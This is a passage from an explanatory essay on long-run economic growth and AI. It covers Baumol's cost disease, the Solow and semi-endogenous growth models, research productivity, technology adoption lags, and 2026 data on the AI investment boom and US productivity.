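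How GDP is measured also makes a large difference for the United States. *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2019) measures postwar GDP in investment goods, in consumption goods and with the Fisher index. In investment goods, growth averaged 1.03 percentage points a year more than on the Fisher index, and its long-run trend was roughly constant. In consumption goods, growth averaged 0.27 points a year less than on the Fisher index. Growth slowed over time on both the consumption measure and the Fisher index. The measures began to diverge around 1960, when investment goods started getting cheaper relative to consumption. The relative price of consumption rose by 0.63 percent a year from 1955 to 1975 and by 2.33 percent a year from 1995 to 2015.

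They recommend the Fisher index for comparing a model with the data because it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of unit and, under some assumptions about tastes, it approximates the change in people's welfare. If an AI growth model measures output in machines or computing power, that output can grow very fast while GDP, as statisticians measure it, does not. The model's growth rate should therefore not be compared with the historical 2 percent until it has been converted to the GDP measure.

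### How much the shift has slowed growth

William Nordhaus tested Baumol's ideas on American industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). In industries with slow productivity growth, relative prices rose and relative output fell, but these industries' share of the economy grew. The CES formula predicts this when σ is between 0 and 1, because people then buy relatively less of a product that becomes more expensive but spend relatively more on it. Nordhaus estimated that the shift toward these industries slowed productivity growth by 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

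Later estimates are near the bottom of that range. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, used data on 63 industries from 1949 to 2019 to calculate how fast TFP would have grown if every industry had improved as it actually did but kept the share of value added it had around 1950. The drag is that rate minus the actual one.

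| Period | TFP growth with industry shares frozen, percent a year | Actual TFP growth | Drag, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole period | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

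If the industry mix had stayed as it was in 1950, TFP would have been 18 percent higher in 2019. The change in mix also accounts for part of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s. With the mix held fixed, TFP growth still falls sharply in the 1970s, but it partly recovers in the 1980s, when actual growth fell further.

Part of the gap between these figures and Nordhaus's comes from method. Nordhaus compared growth under the first year's industry mix with growth under the last year's, which tends to enlarge the effect, because the actual mix was in between for most of the period. Duernecker and colleagues also adjusted for workers' skills, and they included two recent decades in which the drag was fairly weak. When they used output per unit of labor instead of TFP, the drag fell to 0.16 points a year, and in two of the seven decades the shift raised growth.

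David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi found an effect of similar size by extending Hulten's theorem to large changes, which also shift the sectors' weights. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), they estimated that the rising sales shares of slow-growing sectors reduced cumulative American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, or an average of about 0.3 points a year.

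A drag of a quarter of a point is large relative to TFP growth, which would have been only 0.8 percent without it. But it is small next to 2 percent growth in income per person, and it leaves growth well above Baumol's limit of zero. The data are also weakest for the slow-growing service sectors, which matter most to this estimate. Several service industries show falling productivity, including restaurants at −0.5 percent a year, and Duernecker and colleagues suspect that statisticians have missed improvements in quality. If so, part of the shift toward slow sectors is a shift toward sectors whose output is hard to measure.

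They expect the drag to be smaller over the next 70 years. Much of the past drag came from the move out of goods, such as food and manufactures, which now make up only about a fifth of the American economy. Within services, the share of spending going to slowly improving industries grew until the 1970s and then leveled off. In their model, people spend more on slow services as they get richer, but they switch between fast and slow services just readily enough to keep the slow ones from taking over services spending completely. This result relies on an estimated σ of 1.03, and a σ of exactly 1 fits the data almost as well, so the prediction about the very long run is fragile. Over a few decades, spending shares would barely move in either case. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where some stagnant services have expanded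 a great deal.

### The case of computing

Computing is a clear example of a sector that improved enormously while the rest of the economy did not improve at a similar rate. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, a doubling roughly every two years for half a century. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, in part because someone still has to decide which calculation the computer should do.

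In slides from May 2026, Jones charted information technology's share of American value added. It stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, while computers spread into nearly every office, car and pocket. At a 4 percent share, even productivity growth of 20 percent a year in information technology adds only 0.8 percentage points to total growth, which is no larger than past differences in American growth between periods.

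With σ at 0.5, a price that falls to a hundred-millionth of its old level cuts relative spending by a factor of 10,000, so computers' share of spending should have almost vanished instead of staying roughly flat. With σ at 2, computers should have taken over almost the whole economy. The flat share could mean that σ for computing is close to 1. Jones favors another explanation, in which people keep finding new uses for computers, which raises their share, while falling prices on existing uses lower it. These two effects would have roughly canceled out.

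Work on individual tasks supports that reading. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. If tasks are complements, that gap alone would shrink machines' share of costs, while automation raises it by giving machines more tasks. We can't infer the strength of each force from computing's share of GDP, since many combinations of the two would keep that share flat. But the flat share does show that a 40-year boom in one very widely used technology was not enough to make it a large part of the economy.

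AI services could also remain a small share of GDP, however much people use them, if the price of machine-written code or legal advice of a given quality keeps falling rapidly. Perfecting one such sector would raise the economy's output once, by a limited amount.

### When AI would escape the damping

The fast sector loses weight because its productivity grows faster than the slow sector's, regardless of how fast both grow. If AI made productivity grow 5 percentage points a year faster in every sector, relative prices and spending shares would follow the same paths as before, and total growth would be 5 points higher every year. The running example, with σ at 0.5, shows how much the effect on total growth depends on which sectors get the 5 points.

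| Effect of AI | Total growth at once | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Fast sector grows 5 points faster | 8.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Slow sector grows 5 points faster | 8.0% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Both grow 5 points faster | 10.5% | 7.9% | 6.6% |

In the second row, AI speeds up only the fast sector. This initially raises total growth as much as speeding up the slow sector would. But after about 23 years, total growth is lower than it would have been without AI, because the fast sector's share of spending has fallen so much further. People are still better off, with about a quarter more output after 30 years than without AI. Speeding up the slow sector gives a lasting boost, because its share of spending keeps rising.

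The past drag on growth is a poor guide to the size of a future one. In the CES formula, the yearly loss of growth is (1 − σ) × gap² × s(1 − s), where the gap is the difference in productivity growth between the fast and slow sectors and s is the fast sector's share of spending. Because the gap is squared, tripling it makes growth fall nine times as fast from the same starting share. In the American data, productivity grew by about 2 percent a year in goods and 0.3 percent in slow services, a gap of less than 2 points, so the drag built up over decades. An AI boom that raised the gap to 20 or 30 points and stayed within a few sectors would add much more growth at first but fade much sooner.

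Whether AI could speed up the slow sectors depends on what makes them slow. Baumol thought it was the nature of the work, but the data only partly support his list of slow sectors. In Duernecker and colleagues' data, output per unit of labor grew by only 0.65 percent a year in education and 0.11 percent in hospitals and nursing homes, as he would have expected. But it grew by 2.1 percent a year in retailing, which he also listed, compared with an average of 1.2 percent for services. Of 37 service industries, 15 moved between the fast and slow groups from the first half of the period to the second, 11 of them from fast to slow. Together, those 15 make up only about a fifth of the value added in services.

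The slow-improving sectors include legal services and computer systems design as well as hospitals, restaurants and city buses. Language models already do a good deal of the work in law and programming, so AI could plausibly make those industries fast-improving without better robots. Automating cooking, nursing and bus driving would require machines that act in the physical world. If only software improved, these jobs would take a growing share of spending.

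As Baumol recognized, people can also replace a service whose productivity grows slowly with a faster-improving substitute. Broadcasts and recordings gave audiences something close to a live concert and greatly raised output per musician, although a quintet still needs five players. An AI tutor could do the same for teaching if parents accept it in place of a teacher. In the formula, σ between the two kinds of lesson would then be high, and spending would move toward AI tutoring. If parents still want a human teacher, and this preference grows as they get richer, spending will move toward human teaching.

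When the fast-improving technology covers nearly all work, little remains to hold growth back. Jones ran a simulation in which machines improved at the pace of computer chips in every part of the economy, and growth reached 13 percent a year.

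## Why the long-run growth rate has stayed near 2 percent

Averaging keeps growth close to its trend, and the shift of spending toward sectors with slow productivity growth has lowered the trend a little. Neither explains why the trend has been about 2 percent a year rather than 0.5 or 5. Economists usually explain the rate in two steps. More investment raises income but cannot keep it growing, so lasting growth has to come from new ideas. And keeping growth steady has taken more and more research.

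### Why investment alone cannot sustain growth

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 uses nearly the same production formula as growth accounting. It is easiest to follow if technology multiplies labor, so that Y = K^α × (AL)^(1−α), where L is the number of workers and a 1 percent rise in A has the same effect as 1 percent more workers. (With α at one third, A on this scale grows one and a half times as fast as TFP in the earlier formula.)

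In the model, people invest a fixed fraction s of output each year, and a fixed fraction δ of the capital stock wears out, so capital grows by sY − δK. If a workshop doubles its machines without hiring anyone, each worker has twice as many machines to run. With α at one third, output rises by only 26 percent, but wear and tear doubles. As machines accumulate, replacing the old ones takes a growing share of the workshop's investment, until nothing is left to add more. Doubling the workers along with the machines would double output, and the process could go on forever, but investment in machines doesn't produce workers.

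The capital stock ends up growing at the same rate as output, which economists call balanced growth, and the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, settles at s/(n + g + δ). Here s is the share of output invested, n is growth in the number of workers, g is growth in technology, A, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If people invest 20 percent of output, the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent, and 5 percent of capital wears out, then K/Y is 20/8, or 2.5 years' worth of output. Output per worker equals A × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)), where α is the exponent on capital in the production function. If α is one third, the exponent on K/Y is one half.

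If the country doubles its investment rate to 40 percent and keeps it there, the capital-output ratio eventually doubles to 5, and output per worker rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. The remaining gap to the new ratio shrinks at a rate of (1−α)(n + g + δ), about 5.3 percent a year, so half of it is gone after 13 years.

| Years after investment doubles | Capital-output ratio | Output per worker, compared with no change | Growth in output per worker, percent a year |
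|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | the same | 4.7 |
| 13 | 3.75 | 22 percent higher | 2.9 |
| 26 | 4.4 | 32 percent higher | 2.4 |
| 52 | 4.8 | 39 percent higher | 2.1 |
| Long run | 5.0 | 41 percent higher | 2.0 |

If a country doubles its investment rate from 20 to 40 percent of output, growth more than doubles at first and then falls back to 2 percent. Few countries could do this, and the gain is smaller than it looks in the table, because people then consume only 60 percent of output instead of 80. In the long run, their consumption is just 6 percent higher than it would have been.

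US data fit the model's prediction that capital growth follows output growth. Jones reports that the total capital stock has stayed at around three times GDP, and that changes in the capital-output ratio contributed only 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour from 1948 to 2013. The model also explains why growth is fast after a war or a depression and slows once the capital-output ratio returns to normal.

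A boom in building data centers would follow the same path if data centers were like other capital. If the boom permanently raised investment from 20 to 22 percent of output, growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points in the first year, and output per worker would end up about 5 percent higher.

Solow's model explains why growth returns to 2 percent after a disturbance, but not why technology improves at that pace, because it takes the rate of technological progress, g, as given.

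### How ideas drive growth

Paul Romer explained why ideas can sustain long-run growth when capital alone can't. A computer serves one worker at a time, so a million workers need a million computers. A spreadsheet program has to be written only once for a million workers to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person.

In Romer's 1990 model, each researcher adds to the stock of ideas in proportion to the ideas that already exist. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of researchers, and a country that hired ten times as many would grow ten times as fast. That did not happen in the United States, so in 1995 Charles Jones proposed a more general equation:

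dA/dt = R^λ × A^ϕ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the new ideas, because some of them work on the same discovery. The exponent ϕ describes how existing knowledge affects the search. If ϕ is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus helped physics. If it is negative, people found the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work. Romer's model is the special case in which ϕ is exactly 1.

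To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^(1−ϕ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R. The bottom grows at (1−ϕ) times the growth rate of A. In the long run R can grow no faster than the population, at rate n, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent. Setting the two equal gives

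long-run growth rate = λn/(1−ϕ)

When ideas grow faster than this, A^(1−ϕ) grows faster than the number of researchers and growth slows, and when they grow more slowly, growth speeds up. The theory is called semi-endogenous growth because research drives growth, but research subsidies do not change the long-run rate. Doubling the number of researchers temporarily speeds up growth and permanently raises income, much as extra investment does in Solow's model.

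The long-run growth rate depends heavily on ϕ. With λ at 1 and population growing by 1 percent a year, it is 2 percent if ϕ is 0.5, 1 percent if ϕ is 0, and a third of a percent if ϕ is −2. The speed of adjustment varies even more. Jones calculated that growth starting at 2 percent would take 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1 percent if 1−ϕ is 3, 41 years if it is 1, and 203 years if it is 0.2. So growth can stay above its long-run rate for decades or even centuries.

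### Evidence that growth takes more and more research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, the growth rate is total factor productivity (TFP) growth by decade. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D), software and other creative work by the average earnings of college-educated men.

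By that measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since TFP growth fell by a factor of less than two.

Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms that Bloom and colleagues sampled. In the final version of their paper, published in 2020, they wrote that they found the same pattern "everywhere we look".

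In these case studies, research productivity fell within single products too, so the fall for the whole economy can't be due only to spreading researchers over a growing number of products. If λ is 1, the figures imply that 1−ϕ is about 3 for the whole economy, about 0.2 for chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

### Disputes over the measurement

Hardly anyone disputes that research effort has risen much faster than productivity. Economists disagree about why, and the reason affects the long-run forecast.

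Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average researcher has become less able. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because many more people go to college, so research now draws on people who would once have done something else. Their evidence is that researchers who leave research earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than the other graduates they leave behind. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. This kind of decline stops once the research share stops rising, so it shouldn't count toward ϕ. Leaving it out raises the predicted long-run growth rate by half a percentage point, nearly doubling it. The estimate relies on earnings as a guide to research ability, and on an assumed distribution of ability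 in the years without data on job changes.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same year. Research in farming, Alston and Pardey's main example, raises productivity over many later years, and the knowledge it creates can also go out of date.

Callum Jones and colleagues argue that TFP rises by constant amounts. They think R&D data are too incomplete to determine ϕ, because formal R&D covers only a fraction of innovation, so they use TFP alone and infer that ϕ is close to 0. If λ is 1, long-run growth would then equal population growth, three times the rate implied by a ϕ of −2.

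The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked Census records on all American private employers to patents and studied separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Within firms, a 1 percent increase in R&D went with a 0.26 percent increase in patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent at the end. When firms gained patents, their sales per worker also grew, and that link didn't weaken. The growth that patents did not explain fell, especially after 2002. Earlier work had found a decline in patents per research dollar, and Fort and colleagues found the same decline among publicly traded firms, whose share of all patents has shrunk.

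Fort and colleagues' result and Bloom's are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues counted an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and admitted that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. A firm can produce more patents per dollar of R&D while each patent adds less to the economy, and patents cover only some of the ideas that matter. In Fort and colleagues' data, R&D tripled after 1977 while the growth rate of sales per worker stayed roughly flat, so under either interpretation a given rate of growth now takes more research than it used to.

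### Where the postwar 2 percent came from

If long-run growth is tied to population, which grew by only about 1 percent a year, then most of these estimates allow income per person to grow by about 1 percent a year at most. Jones explains growth near 2 percent by arguing that the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for decades. In 2002 Jones calculated that rising education and research intensity (the share of workers doing research) accounted for 80 percent of recent American growth, and world population growth for less than 20 percent. The 2022 version adds the gains from letting talented people into jobs that had been closed to them.

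| Source of growth in income per person since the 1950s | Points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | The gain ends once everyone is in the right job |
| Growth in the number of workers | 0.3 | Lasts as long as the population grows |
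| Larger share of people with jobs | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More capital relative to output | 0.0 | Diminishing returns |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Jones breaks growth into its sources with what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, mostly by subtraction. Schooling rose by a little under one year per decade, and each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, which adds about half a point to annual growth. The share of people with jobs also rose, from about 55 to 62 percent. Subtracting both contributions from 2 percent growth leaves 1.3 points for total factor productivity (TFP), measured as a multiplier on labor. Jones attributes 0.3 of those points to better use of talent, based on a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, but notes that another study found the allocation of resources in manufacturing worsened over time. The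 remaining point comes from new ideas.

Jones divided that percentage point of growth by assuming that 1 percent more researchers eventually raises income per person by a third of a percent. Since the labor force grew by about 1 percent a year, its growth accounts for a third of the point, and the growing share of workers in research accounts for the rest. This split depends heavily on the assumed one third. Some estimates based on where migrants settled range from 0.7 to 1.3, though Jones suspects that they partly reflect activity that only moved from one region to another. At a value of 1, labor force growth would explain the whole point, and long-run growth would be 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent, which is still well below 2 percent.

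Four of the five sources that contributed anything have a ceiling. Once all four reach their ceilings, only population growth will be left. On this view, the steadiness of American growth is partly a coincidence. In the model, growth tends toward a fixed rate far below 2 percent. It stayed near 2 percent because Americans kept raising schooling and research at a fairly steady pace for generations, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Growth didn't speed up as research and education expanded because the expansion was making up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Without it, growth would have slowed.

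Some of these sources already seem to be weakening. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of education, twice as much as those born in the 1880s, but later cohorts have gotten no more. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. Across the rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. This weakening fits the slow productivity growth since about 2003, but it doesn't explain the slowdown of 1973, when schooling and research were both still rising.

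The ceilings may still be a long way off. Only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research. If China, India and other countries raised the number of researchers three- to sevenfold, Jones estimates, that could add 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to growth over a century. Women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points. Population growth works in the other direction. In the rich countries as a group, women now have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking. If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, the stock of ideas stops at some finite level and income per person stops with it. (How population and growth moved together over earlier centuries is a separate question, taken up with past changes in the growth rate.)

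### What changes if people are no longer scarce

Both models tie growth to the number of people. In Solow's, investment cannot produce labor. In the research equation, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever. AI that only makes workers or researchers more productive leaves those limits in place, so it raises the level of income, possibly over decades, but not the long-run growth rate. AI that does the work itself lets firms produce labor by investing, so neither limit holds in its present form.

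Better researchers would not be enough to sustain growth if their number stopped rising. Jones concluded that their quality probably couldn't keep improving. Each year of education raises a person's productivity by a roughly fixed percentage, and a career has room for only so many years of it. This limit comes from the length of a human life, so it need not apply to software.

The equation also shows how fast research effort would have to grow in a takeoff. If 1−ϕ is 3 and λ is 1, research effort must grow by 30 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 10 percent a year. US research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s. No country could train scientists fast enough to reach 30 percent, but it may be possible to add computers that fast.

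Whether so much extra effort would raise growth depends partly on the measurement dispute. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is more researchers, which AI could supply. If the problem lies in what happens after a discovery, such as regulation or weak competition, many more discoveries could leave growth about where it is. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) suggest another obstacle, a shortage of research capital, which they blame for the apparent difficulty of finding ideas. Using American data from 1968 to 2019, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between research workers and research capital, which makes the two complements. If they are right, a shortage of laboratories would soon limit what millions of AI researchers could add.

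## How slow adoption spreads out the effect of a new technology

In the research equation, an idea raises output as soon as someone has it. In practice, people often take decades to put a new technology to full use, so its gains arrive gradually. Even a large improvement may add only a fraction of a percentage point to growth in any one year. Anyone who expects a sudden AI boom must believe that firms will adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity or computers.

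### From invention to measured output

Many firms wait to buy a new technology until it is cheap and reliable, and their old equipment still works in the meantime. Once they buy it, they have to reorganize their work to take advantage of it, which means training people and changing who does what. Often they also need other new things to go with it, as electric cars need charging stations.

Old equipment slows adoption even when the new kind is clearly better. Suppose a factory owner makes a product on an old machine that was paid for long ago and costs $90 a unit to run. A new machine would cost $70 a unit to run, but buying it would add $30, for a total of $100. The owner does better to keep the old machine until it wears out. Someone building a new factory would choose the new machine, because another machine of the old type would cost $120 a unit in total. If 5 percent of the old machines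 wear out each year, half are still running after about 14 years, and a tenth after 45. The wait is much shorter for computers, which firms replace every few years.

### How much the delay lowers yearly growth

Suppose a technology will eventually raise output by 20 percent in an economy that otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. Growth rises to nearly 4 percent if the benefits spread evenly over 10 years, but to only about 2.5 percent if they spread evenly over 40. In both cases output ends up 20 percent higher than it would have been, and growth then returns to 2 percent. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a technology that eventually multiplies output by ten.

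| Years the gain takes to spread | Points added to yearly growth by a 20 percent gain | Points added by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 58 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 6 |

Slow adoption can hide the effect of an ordinary technology in the growth statistics, but not the effect of a tenfold gain. Even spread over 40 years, a tenfold gain would raise annual growth by 6 percentage points, to about four times its usual rate.

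Slow adoption also delays growth without lowering it permanently. Suppose a new technology worth 20 percent of output arrives every ten years. If each one takes 10 years to spread, annual growth is 1.8 percentage points higher. If each takes 40 years, then after the first few decades four are always spreading at once, each adding nearly half a point, so growth is again 1.8 points higher. So if AI keeps improving, slow adoption only postpones the effect, which matters most for forecasts that name a date.

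### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known example of slow adoption comes from Paul David, an economist at Stanford. In 1990, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, David used the spread of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.)

Electricity supplied 10 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and 80 percent in 1930, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). Most of the resulting productivity gain came in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that manufacturing's total factor productivity (TFP), its output relative to the capital and labor it used, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for some thirty years. From 1919 to 1929, TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year.

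Factories that ran on steam or water power drove their machines through heavy rotating shafts and belts. At first, owners added electric motors to this system, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then take out the shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings, and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through the plant. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

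David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. Electricity did not become much cheaper until after 1914–1917, when large regional utilities took over from generators in individual plants. Replacing factories that still worked was also rarely profitable. In the 1920s, when investment was strong, firms built new plants designed for electric power.

Electricity was only one cause of the boom, however. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright think the boom was so large because the new factories and the new labor market came at the same time. That makes it risky to assume that a similar boom will follow every slow start.

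The boom was also much smaller in the economy as a whole. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by about 22 percent, or 2 percent a year, in the whole private economy. The gains within manufacturing were broad, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so David and Wright call the 1920s "yeast-like". Bakker and colleagues reject that description for the economy as a whole. Both can be right, since most people worked outside factories.

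### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers followed a similar path. Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," and *Why AI is raising worker productivity* applies his remark to AI. Growth in output per hour picked up around 1995, more than two decades after the first microprocessor, and stayed faster until about 2004. By then, output per hour was a little over a tenth higher than it would have been on the old trend. Growth then slowed again, as it does in the worked example once a technology has spread.

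In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed that a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve. It arises because statisticians count a new server as investment but mostly ignore the time employees spend learning to use it and redesigning their work around it.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns five of them to reorganize its work around a new system. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, even though the five are building something valuable. If the reorganization eventually lets every worker produce 8 percent more and the five return to their old jobs, output rises from 95 to 108. Measured productivity then jumps by nearly 14 percent, although the firm is only 8 percent more productive than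 when it started.

The J-curve lowers measured growth for a whole economy only while uncounted investment is rising as a share of output. To hide an extra percentage point of growth a year for five years, that investment would have to rise by about 5 percent of GDP, which in the United States is more than $1.5 trillion a year. The J-curve could plausibly hide half a percentage point of annual growth from AI for a few years, but it could not hide explosive growth.

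### Measured adoption lags

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and economists may have picked them because they fit the story. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends this work to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years.

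| Technology | Year of invention, as dated in the study | Average lag before countries adopted it, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The strong trend toward shorter lags is mostly in digital technology. Solar power and electric cars took decades to arrive, even though the study dates both after 1950. It counts electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars around 1900. The only technologies in the sample from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network. Phone companies could add these to networks they already ran, and the data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

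These lags also count only the time until a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there depend on it. By that standard, AI has almost no lag, because most people with a web browser could try ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. But electricity also reached American factories decades before the productivity boom.

### Fast but shallow use of AI

Firms are taking up AI faster than factories took up electricity, though the figures for each measure different things. The share of American businesses that use AI rose by about 7 percentage points between November 2025 and October 2026, a pace of 8 points a year. Electricity's share of factory power rose by a little over 2 points a year between 1900 and 1930. A firm counts as an AI user if one employee used a chatbot in the past two weeks, while electricity's share measures how much of the power running factory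 machines was electric.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though use is growing rapidly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. The gains they could measure were smaller than the ones they perceived, and came mainly from new products and higher demand, with less from cutting costs.

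### Building AI and using it

The largest visible effect of AI on the American economy comes from building it. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes part of the strength to the AI buildout. In the first official estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent annual rate and software investment at 9.6 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Consumer spending also grew quickly, so AI was not the only cause.

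Spending on data centers adds less to GDP than these numbers suggest, because the United States imports much of the equipment. If a company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, investment rises by $30,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Only the American part of the project adds to GDP, such as construction, power equipment and software written in the country. After adjusting for imports, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that AI-related spending added meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that rising imports offset much of it in some quarters.

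Measured growth also depends on price estimates. The US government first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised the figure to 4.3 percent. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) quotes the official explanation that statisticians had received new data on software prices. If prices rose less than they had thought, the same spending bought more software.

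Building a data center raises GDP whether or not anyone later finds it useful. To see whether AI makes work more productive, we need to look at output per hour. In nonfarm businesses, it rose 2.1 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is above the average of 1.6 percent since 2007 but below the 2.3 percent average of the six decades before that.

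Quarterly figures look more dramatic and are less reliable. The bureau first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), then raised the estimate to 4.9 percent in December (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026*, 2026). If the estimates for earlier quarters stayed the same, the rise over the year would be about 2.4 percent. Part of the increase probably comes from the same software prices that raised GDP. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

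Carollo and colleagues think AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

### Why productivity looks normal while AI improves so fast

AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, yet output per hour is growing at close to its usual rate. Carollo and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carried a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI discussed whether AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. AI proved it in a little over one year.

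Optimists think the gap is an ordinary adoption lag. In their view, firms are still learning what to do with AI, the uncounted cost of learning lowers measured productivity, and the benefits will follow as they did with electric motors. Carollo and colleagues lean toward this view of the future, expecting large and lasting productivity effects. Some optimists think the benefits have already begun. Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that newly revised data showed signs of gains from AI.

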